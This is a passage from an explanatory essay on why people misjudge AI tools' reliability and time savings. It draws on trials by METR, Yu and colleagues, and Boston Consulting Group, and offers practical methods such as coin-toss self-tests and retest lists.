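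### From cheap trials to costly work

Wrong beliefs about which tasks an AI does well may do no harm until the stakes rise. A user gains from relying on a tool without checking its answers when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. In the mathematics experiment, people expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved about 82% of both. The results of acting on those beliefs would have depended on the stakes.

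| Harm of a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a right one | 50% | Relies on it, correctly | Relies on it, correctly |
| Three times as large | 75% | Relies on it, correctly | Avoids it, mistakenly |
| Six times as large | 86% | Relies on it, mistakenly | Avoids it, correctly |

At low stakes, this user makes the right decision every time, so they have no reason to notice that their beliefs are wrong. The same beliefs lead them to under-use the AI when the penalty for an error is three times as large, and to over-rely on it when the penalty is six times as large.

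Higher stakes may make people check more, but they won't necessarily make people draw better conclusions from what they have seen. Participants in all these experiments could gain or lose cents, or a couple of dollars at most. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which even very large rewards made little difference to errors in updating beliefs. None of the three studies followed people from a low-stakes task to a high-stakes one, so any claim about how they would behave in the second is an inference.

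If people do expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do, easy, low-stakes tasks make poor trials. Writing a decent birthday message does little to raise a user's opinion of a chatbot, because anyone could write one. But a ridiculous mistake in the message may make the user give up before trying a hard task on which the chatbot might have impressed them. A hard task whose answer the user already knows would be a better trial.

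Success on a hard task can instead lead people to trust an AI too much. A lawyer who has seen a chatbot produce a subtle legal argument may assume that it can also count the days to a filing deadline, because any colleague who could make the argument could do that too. Gans points out that a model can answer one request correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, and that rare but serious failures matter most in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Much of the work in those fields is easy, like copying a figure from a table, and people seldom double-check it when a competent colleague has done it. A lawyer testing a chatbot on an old case should therefore check the dates and figures as carefully as the argument.

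## Estimates of time saved before and after using AI

The experiments so far tested whether people can tell when an AI is likely to be right. People also try AI tools to see whether they save time. They misjudge this badly, and using the tools does not reliably correct their estimates, even though time savings should be easier to learn about because anyone can time a task.

### Small tasks with and without a chatbot

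*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 American adults. The studies used 12 kinds of small task, such as adding numbers, summarizing a passage or reviewing a water bottle, each in an easy and a harder version. In one task, people named one Olympic medallist in the easy version and five in the harder version. Even the harder versions took less than five minutes without help.

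In the second study, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how long each would take them, alone and with AI. Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned another sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot from OpenAI on the task page, and timed them with a hidden timer. The researchers used separate samples because people who have already thought about a task may do it faster, though 307 people ended up in both.

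| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but thought that tasks with AI would take half as long as they actually did. The real saving was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who instead predicted the effect of help from a highly intelligent person expected to save only about 11 seconds, so most of the optimism was specific to AI.

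AI slowed people down by 10 seconds on the easy versions, which implies that it saved them about 25 seconds on the harder ones. It helped most with writing a five-sentence product review (89 seconds saved) and tidying up a rambling paragraph (81 seconds). People took 35 seconds longer when they asked it what colour white and black make. Most of the time with AI went on people's own work, with an average of 49 seconds spent on the prompt and 38 seconds on reading and using the reply, so a faster model would not have helped much.

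In a companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic problem. Instead, AI slowed them down by nearly two minutes, mainly because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. The two papers may share participants, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

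AI did make the tasks feel easier, by 0.62 points on a seven-point effort scale, though people had expected 0.90. The companion paper suggests that people may mistake saved effort for saved time, which seems plausible. However, the people making the predictions had not done the tasks immediately beforehand, so any confusion must have come from their earlier use of AI. They don't seem to have learned much about speed from that use, since frequent users in the companion paper predicted time savings no better than infrequent users.

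### How two tasks with AI changed the next choice

The other two studies looked at whether people choose to use AI when they don't have to. In the first, 498 people could use the chatbot on any of four tasks, and did so 47% of the time. Yu and colleagues had asked a separate sample how they would prefer to do the tasks, and those people chose AI 33% of the time. On the easy versions, participants used the chatbot 38% of the time, compared with the 20% who said they would prefer to, and about a fifth of participants used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

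The comparison is not quite fair, because stating a preference is different from deciding whether to use a chatbot that is already on the page. Yu and colleagues also counted a single prompt as use, even if the person was only checking an answer or curious about what the AI would say. Still, the study suggests that people use AI on tasks where they would say they didn't need it.

The third study comes closest to testing learning from low-stakes trials. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. People who had filled in the questionnaire behaved much like those who had worked alone, so the difference came from practice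 with AI.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that doing the tasks alone was faster. Most agreed to some extent, and on easy tasks they were generally right. Those who had started with AI agreed about a third of a point less on a seven-point scale, so two tasks of experience had made their views slightly less accurate.

This could have other explanations. Someone who already has a chatbot open may keep using it out of inertia, and one participant gave almost exactly that reason. The question about speed also came after people had chosen how to work, so some who had used AI may have been justifying their choice. But neither explanation offers much encouragement for the advice to experiment. Nobody showed the participants their times, and nobody who had used AI on a task learned how long it would have taken without it, so trying the tool didn't give them the information they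 needed to judge its speed.

The studies covered one short session, with tasks so small that typing a request was a large part of the work. A tool that drafts a reply without being asked would save much of that time, and newer models may give answers that take less time to use. Losing 10 seconds on an easy task does little harm, but the results would matter more if people made the same mistake about work that takes hours.

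### Sixteen programmers who thought they had been faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the measured effect on speed is out of date, but the trial remains useful because it compared the developers' estimates of the time saved with the measured result.

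The developers first forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, predicting savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

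The developers were free to stop using AI, so Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about its usefulness as a likely cause of the slowdown. Other likely causes were that the developers already knew their code very well, and that the tools performed poorly on large, old projects and couldn't use knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before giving up and solving it by hand.

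Some participants may have been willing to trade speed for ease, which could be a good reason to use AI. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If work that feels easier also seems to go faster, the reduced effort might help explain their incorrect estimate that AI saved them 20% of their time.

### What the developers did know

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks AI would help with most than how much time it would save. The higher the saving they forecast, the smaller the slowdown, and on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down. But their forecasts were far too optimistic. If they had lowered every forecast by about 40 percentage points, they would have expected AI to make roughly no difference on the most promising tasks and to slow them down on the rest, which is close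 to what happened. The groups are small, so this pattern is tentative.

It is less clear what the developers had learned from practice. All but one had used language models before, most for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. AI slowed down those who had used Cursor about as much as the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the slowdown, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

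The data at first showed a speed-up of about 25% after more than 50 hours of Cursor use, but this came from a single developer. A second developer, who had misreported their experience, later told Becker and colleagues that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brought the estimated speed-up to about zero.

Fifty hours is five times Mollick's rule of thumb for learning what AI does well and badly. The task-by-task forecasts suggest that the developers had learned some of this, but they had not learned whether the tool saved them time overall. After weeks of use, their estimate of the time saved was 20%, which was hardly more accurate than their initial forecast of 24%.

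### A second trial with missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and they now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

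METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

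A trial that leaves out a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time could miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% on each, or one hour out of 20 in total. If the developer also has a 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours, the total saving rises to 19 hours out of 40, or 47.5%, but a trial without that task would still show a saving of 5%.

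This assumes that the developer is right about the big task. METR's released data allow a partial check, because developers again made forecasts before each toss. A reanalysis of those data estimates that AI cut completion times by about 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. So their forecasts seem to have been somewhat informative, as in 2025, and AI probably would have helped more than usual on the tasks they held back.

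The reanalysis can't show how much more, because its author tried different cut-offs, favoured one that gave a large difference, and gave no margin of error for the 12%. The tasks for which developers had the highest hopes are also the most likely to be missing from it. An attempt to allow for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately favourable to AI, raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

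The second trial therefore gives some evidence that AI had begun to speed these developers up, and METR believes that it had. It also shows that a belief is hard to check once people are confident in it, because developers who won't do a kind of task by hand get no new information about how long that takes. This is the reverse of Gans's abstention trap, in which people who avoid using AI for a task never find out that the AI has improved.

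### What people say when nobody is timing them

In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast. For value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

Estimates of how much AI increases a worker's speed and how much it increases the value of their work can differ and both be correct. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand might have taken ten times as long, but the researcher would never have done that because the project didn't need a dashboard. Counting the hours "saved" on such tasks overstates how useful AI is, since nobody would have spent them. To answer the question about value, a worker has to imagine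 which tasks they would have done instead and how long those would have taken.

METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR leans towards thinking they lowered their estimates because they had the 2025 trial in mind. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

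The survey and the trials differ too much for a direct comparison. By spring 2026 the tools were newer, and the survey's respondents had different jobs, with many able to choose work that suited AI. A real threefold speed-up on some tasks is quite possible. But respondents also recalled that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, during the trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Someone whom AI had slowed down at that time might well report the same gain.

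### The comparison users don't see

The time AI saves on a task is the difference between two numbers:

time saved = time without AI − time with AI.

A user can observe how long a task takes with AI or without it, but not both. If a chatbot has already written a report, writing it again by hand would not show how long a first attempt would have taken, because the second attempt benefits from the first. The user therefore has to guess how much time the chatbot saved, and can keep guessing wrong however often they use it.

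Estimates of how long work would take without AI may also become less accurate over time. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, a 2026 interview study, describes how system administrators soon got used to the faster pace and then found work done by hand slow and frustrating. They also tended not to count the effort of writing prompts, rewriting them and checking the results. If other people react the same way, they will overestimate how long a task takes without AI and underestimate how long it takes with AI.

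Not seeing how long a task would take without AI does not fully explain why people misjudge the time saved. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people accurately predicted how long they would take alone but misjudged how long they would take with AI, even though a user could observe the time with AI. But few people time themselves while chatting with an AI, so in practice they may know neither time.

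Experience of working both with and without AI is also not enough to estimate the time saved accurately. The developers in METR's first trial did about half of their tasks without AI and recorded how long every task took. They could have compared the two groups of tasks themselves, but the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference is easy to miss without calculating it.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from records of work by seven METR staff, how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. METR had only 34 known times to check the estimates against. It thinks the method probably overstates the savings, because people tend to do tasks they specialize in and so would have needed less time than an average engineer.

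Epoch AI, a research institute, used the same approach on 41 people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It estimates that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. But without AI these engineers would have built less, or built it differently, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

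### Tossing a coin

A user can get a fair estimate of how much time AI saves by running a small version of METR's experiment, randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. The estimate has to come from comparing the two groups, because no single task can show the time saved.

1. Write down what the task is and how long it would take by hand.
2. Toss a coin. Heads means using AI, and tails means working without it.
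3. Time the work from start to finish, including writing prompts, checking the output and fixing it.
4. After enough tasks, divide each actual time by its estimate and compare the typical ratio in the two groups.

Suppose that tasks done by hand typically take 1.25 times their estimates and tasks done with AI take 1.00 times theirs. The time with AI is then 1.00/1.25, or 80%, of the time by hand, a saving of 20%. Overly optimistic estimates don't distort this comparison if they are equally optimistic in both groups, which is why the estimate has to come before the coin toss. Without the toss, people would give AI the tasks that suit it, and the difference in times would reflect the choice of tasks more than the effect of the tool.

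The number of tasks this takes depends on the size of the effect and on how unpredictable the tasks are. For an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, the number is roughly

*n* = 31σ² / (ln *k*)²,

where *k* is the time with AI as a share of the time by hand, and σ measures how widely actual times scatter around the estimates, on a logarithmic scale. The margin of error in METR's first trial implies a σ of about 0.62, meaning that tasks commonly took nearly twice as long as expected or little more than half as long. With that much scatter, the numbers come out as follows.

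| If AI cuts the time to | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One third | About 10 |
| One half | About 25 |
| Four fifths | About 240 |

These are approximations, and the smallest numbers should be a little higher. Someone whose tasks are very similar would need fewer. But the test is clearly good at detecting large effects and poor at detecting small ones. A person who believes AI makes them three times as fast could check this within a week or two.

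Mike Judge, a software developer, compared how long his own tasks took with and without AI in 2025. According to his post *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), quoted on the blog jmason.ie, his median task took 21% longer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to know whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He could already tell that it was not doubling his speed, which is what he had wanted to know.

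The difficulties METR met in its second trial apply here too. The user has to toss the coin for every task of the kind being tested, including those they would hate to do by hand, or the test will miss the tasks where AI might help most. If doing half the tasks by hand is too much, the user can roll a die or draw a card to assign one task in four to be done by hand, but the test then needs about a third more tasks for the same precision. The user also has to keep the job the same after the toss, because it is tempting to add features or polish when AI makes them easy.

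Some of METR's developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an agent ran in the background. In such cases, the time a developer spends working on the task would be a better measure than the time until it is finished.

For most people the test is easiest with short, frequent tasks, such as replying to routine emails or cleaning up spreadsheets. Twenty-five of those might take an afternoon, and it does no harm if some take a few extra minutes. The result will only apply to similar tasks, and a new version of the tool may change it.

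### Fast and right are separate questions

The coin toss measures speed. Users who stop timing when the AI answers will find it very fast, even when the answer is wrong, so they should keep timing until they have checked and corrected the result. If they can't check it, as with much of the advice people get from chatbots, the test can't show whether the time was well spent.

To keep the two questions separate, Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times. They removed only about 2% of answers with AI and 5% of those without, so both groups did acceptable work.

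A user can look up whether a particular citation exists, and learn something from each check, but they can't look up whether AI saved time on a particular task. They can only learn that as an average over many tasks. Users who check AI output carefully can still misjudge how it affects their speed. In METR's first trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and they rejected most of its suggestions. They still misjudged its effect on their time, perhaps partly because they overlooked how long the checking took.

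A tool can also be completely reliable and still not be worth using. If a chatbot always correctly says what colour white and black make, people have good reason to trust it, but they would get the answer sooner on their own.

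## Consultants, a task the model got wrong, and the effect of better models

In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), consultants who used AI on a strategy case finished sooner and argued more persuasively than colleagues who didn't, but were more often wrong. Mollick and his co-authors ran the experiment, and the journal version of their paper is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

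### A new shoe and a misleading spreadsheet

The 758 participants did one task without AI, to measure their ability. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, to use OpenAI's GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it well. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonus, and supervisors would hear about the top 20%.

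About half of them (385) developed an idea for a new shoe in up to 18 steps, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did such work well. The other 373 advised a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers revised this case several times so that consultants would solve it but GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance.

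| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time to reach the last step | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

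AI improved consultants' work on the shoe by every measure, but on the brand case it reduced the share of correct recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow its answer, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Most consultants with AI still got the case right. But of those who would have solved it without AI, access to GPT-4 misled at least one in six, and access plus the overview misled at least 29%.

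The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer. AI raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. Adding the estimated gains to the averages for people without AI suggests that a typical wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7, compared with about 6 for a typical right one written without it. These figures are rough, because only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong. Still, a manager judging by the text alone could easily have preferred the wrong advice.

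The size of the drop is weak evidence of how much harm AI does in consulting generally, because it comes from one case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They used the version available in April 2023, and current models are far more capable. The findings on how people responded to a fluent wrong answer in their own field are more likely to remain relevant.

### What the prompting overview did

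On the shoe tasks, consultants who had received the overview produced slightly better work than those with access alone. On the brand case, they were right less often, by about 11 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.082 implies a margin of error from about 22 points worse to 1 point better. The overview group also spent almost five minutes less on the case, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

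The overview may have made people better at getting GPT-4 to do the work but no better at noticing when the work was bad. They may also have taken the company's instructions as a sign that the tool suited the task. Either way, a little familiarity with the tool seems to have made people rely on it more without making them better at judging when to trust it, although other kinds of training might do better.

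The overview taught consultants how to prompt GPT-4 but did not have them check its answers against known ones, so it was not a low-stakes trial. Consultants took the initial ability test without AI, so the first task on which the experiment gave the brand group GPT-4 was the one the model was likely to fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that these systems "appear to be best learned via ongoing user trial and error", but they did not test this. They also warn that AI's success on neighbouring tasks can lead people to rely on it too much, which the experiment can't confirm because nobody worked on both the shoe and the brand case.

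A consultant who had first tried GPT-4 on an old case with a known answer might have been more careful. If GPT-4 got most such cases wrong, one or two would have been enough to reveal the problem, but so few will usually reveal no errors in a tool that is nearly always right.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, measures how often current models fail on easy questions. The test has 544 questions in groups of four, each made up of one original question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

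The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the stricter score credits a model for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. Each of the top five solved every group at least once, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency.

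These error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The human raters made mistakes too, averaging 90.8% on one attempt, according to Faisal, below the best models' scores.

Two models with the same success rate on a single try can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one model always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance on every task. If each model attempts every task five times, the first will solve 80 tasks on all five attempts, and the second only about 33. One success is therefore a good reason to trust the first model with that task again, but not the second.

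Real models differ in how consistently they succeed. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of how well AI agents reason about cause and effect in data, gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On tasks marked right or wrong, GPT-6 Astra was almost as likely to succeed on every attempt as to succeed at least once. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6, the two chances were far apart by five attempts, so a single run made them look more reliable than they were. When the task was to estimate a number, all three models sometimes made errors about ten times as large as in their best attempts.

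### A long run without an error

If a tool's errors are independent and it makes them at a rate of *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The best models got about 3% of Kelly and colleagues' questions wrong. The table compares that error rate with those of a much worse tool and a much better one.

| Error rate | No error in 10 trials | No error in 50 trials | No error in 100 trials |
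|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |

Ten trials without an error are good evidence that a tool is not among the worst. Suppose a user thinks a tool is equally likely to have an error rate of 20% or 3%. After ten successes, the chance that it has the lower rate rises from 50% to 87%. But if the two equally likely rates are 3% and 0.5%, ten successes raise the chance of the lower rate only to 56%, and 50 successes raise it only to 78%. A user could work with these two tools for weeks without noticing a difference, although one makes six times as many errors.

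The table also assumes that the user notices every error. A user who notices half of them would have a 47% chance of noticing none in 50 trials with the 3% tool, and a 22% chance in 100.

A more accurate tool is still better for most purposes, but people can lose some of the benefit if they stop checking. Suppose a user checks everything from a tool with a 20% error rate and catches nine errors out of ten. Two errors per 100 answers get through. If the user switches to a tool with a 3% error rate and stops checking after a good month, three get through. Where errors do little harm, one extra error may be worth accepting to avoid 100 checks.

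Small error rates also add up when a job has many steps, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If each step has an independent 3% chance of going wrong and nothing is corrected, a 23-step job is more likely than not to contain at least one error. Someone who has tried an AI agent only on single questions may therefore expect too much of it on long jobs. But agents can sometimes catch their own mistakes, so this calculation may be too pessimistic.

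### Errors that come in clusters

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of the groups. If it had had the same 97.8% chance of success on every question and every attempt, that figure would have been about 70%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of groups. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. Mistakes about position, direction or path accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. More time to reason helped the models much less with images than with text.

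When a tool's errors cluster in one kind of request, users are less likely to find them by chance, but a few deliberate trials of that kind will probably reveal them. Suppose a tool's overall error rate is 3%, but all the errors occur on one kind of request, which makes up 5% of a user's work and fails 60% of the time. Three trials of that kind have a 94% chance of producing an error. In ordinary work, the user would need about 90 requests to have the same chance of seeing one. A user whose work never includes that kind of request could go years without seeing an error, then see several in the first week of a new job that does.

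This strengthens the case for Gans's advice to test where one is least sure. Almost any hour with an older model would have produced some instructive failures, but a user of a better model has to look for them. Counting objects in photographs would be a sensible place to start, though users can't aim trials at weaknesses nobody suspects.

### An update that moves the errors

After a user learns a model's weak spots, a new version may have different ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. If they make up a tenth of her patients and account for all the errors,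 the updated system is wrong for one in five of them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updating an AI with an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and at first it was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the recommendation, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Always accepting and always computing both earned zero on average, so workers had to learn when Marvin failed, which might be on blue squares, for instance, to make money.

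Halfway through the 150-round game, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible: it removed old errors without adding new ones, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For others it was incompatible and introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Compatible updates improved results, but incompatible ones made them worse than no update at all because workers had to learn a new pattern.

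The game's payoffs show how much an outdated rule can matter. Suppose blue squares make up a fifth of all objects, Marvin originally fails on every one of them, and a worker has learned to accept everything else.

| Version of Marvin | Earnings per round with the old rule | Earnings per round with an updated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 80% right | 3.2 cents | – |
| Updated, 85% right, fails only on some blue squares | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
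| Updated, 85% right, fails only on other objects | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

In the second row, a worker who follows the old rule slightly under-uses Marvin, still computing for blue squares that Marvin now gets right. In the third, the worker over-relies on Marvin and loses nearly all the earnings, even though Marvin is more accurate than before. Over-reliance costs more because a wrong answer loses four times what a right one gains. The game's workers learned the outcome of every round, and their results eventually steadied after the update, but a user without that feedback might keep applying the old rule.

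Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in simple prediction programs, as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

They trained one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second version ranked cases better overall, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. These were not language models, and going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot update makes something worse. But they show that a new version can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right.

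As tools become more accurate, updates can add fewer new errors. If an updated version is right 99% of the time, it can add errors in at most 1% of cases. But those errors may all fall on a task the user stopped checking long ago, as happened with the doctor's elderly patients.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues emphasise change in the other direction, since any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Kelly and colleagues' test gives some indication of how fast this can happen. They wrote the original questions in May and June 2026 and kept those that at least one model of the time had answered incorrectly. By November, the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. This evidence is weak, because a single error by one earlier model was enough for a question to be kept.

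Moving to a company's most powerful model may not help with every task either. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal describes as Google's flagship, ranked last among the five leaders on the strict score, behind Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### A list of failures, and a list of successes

Mollick suggests keeping a list of tasks that AI has failed at and trying them again when a new model comes out. This is an easy way out of the abstention trap. Nothing depends on the result, and a retest may take only a few minutes because the user already has the request and knows what a good answer looks like.

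Retesting a list of past failures can correct only under-use. To catch new errors, a user also needs a list of tasks that the old version did well, especially those they no longer check. Ten retests of one such task would have an 89% chance of exposing a new error rate of 20%, but only a 26% chance of exposing one of 3%. A user can therefore rely on a short list to detect that an update has made the model much worse at a task, but not to confirm that the task is still safe to leave unchecked.

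Luck can also make a tool seem to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of success on every task, and a user tries 100 tasks once each. About 20 will fail. If the user retests those 20 on the same version, about 16 will succeed, which looks like a big improvement. If the user retests the 80 that succeeded, about 16 will fail, which looks like a sharp decline.

The remedy is to try a task several times, with small changes to the wording or the material, before adding it to either list, and to repeat the trials after an update. Someone who tests a chatbot on reading charts could use four different charts instead of the same one four times. If the chatbot goes from no successes in four to four in four, it has very probably improved at the task, but a rise from two to three may not reflect any change in its ability.

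## Why people stop after a bad trial or never try

Retesting a tool's old failures helps only people who still use the tool. Others give up after one disappointing answer or never start, so they never see results that could change their minds.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a bias that arises when people repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids all stove lids, even cold ones. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) points out that people treat restaurants the same way. Someone who has a bad meal at a good restaurant doesn't go back and so never learns that the meal was unusual, while someone who has a good meal at a bad restaurant goes back and learns that the good meal was the exception.

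Suppose 1,000 people try an AI tool that is right 80% of the time, and each quits if the first answer is wrong. About 200 will leave believing the tool is poor, and no later trial will correct them. The other 800 start out slightly too optimistic, but further trials bring their estimates down to about 80%.

If the tool is right only 20% of the time, about 200 of 1,000 people will get a good first answer and think too highly of it. They keep using it, and after three more trials fewer than two of them will still have a perfect record. Continued use therefore tends to correct undeserved optimism, but people who stop after a bad first answer miss the trials that could correct undeserved pessimism.

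This depends on users seeing the errors. If they notice only half of them, a tool that is right 80% of the time will seem right 90% of the time. About 100 of the 1,000 will quit after the first answer and so underuse the tool. The rest will come to overestimate its accuracy by 10 points and rely on it too much.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise even if people don't quit but only try something less often after a bad start. Suppose users of the 80% tool try it twice, then ten more times if both answers were right but only once more otherwise. If they judge the tool by the share of right answers they have seen, their estimates will average 74%. The average is too low because the first two results make up two of the three results after a bad start, but only two of twelve after a good one. The bias fades as people collect more results.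 It is larger when results vary more, so it is especially likely with a tool whose abilities are uneven.

Nobody in these examples reasons badly about the evidence they have. According to Denrell, even ideal Bayesian learners have beliefs that are right only on average. More than half of them end up with a belief that is too low, while a minority end up well above the average.

Users can protect themselves by deciding in advance how many trials to give a tool.

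| When the user gives up | Chance of giving up on a tool that is right 80% of the time | Chance of carrying on with a tool that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The first trial fails | 20% | 40% |
| The first two trials both fail | 4% | 64% |
| At least three of the first five trials fail | 6% | 32% |

Waiting for a second failure before quitting keeps most of the people who would otherwise have left a good tool, but, as Denrell and March warn, it also keeps more people using a bad one. Five trials reduce both errors compared with one, and if the tasks are low-stakes, the extra trials require little besides time. Staying with a bad tool is also easier to correct than leaving a good one, since the user keeps seeing it fail.

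### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

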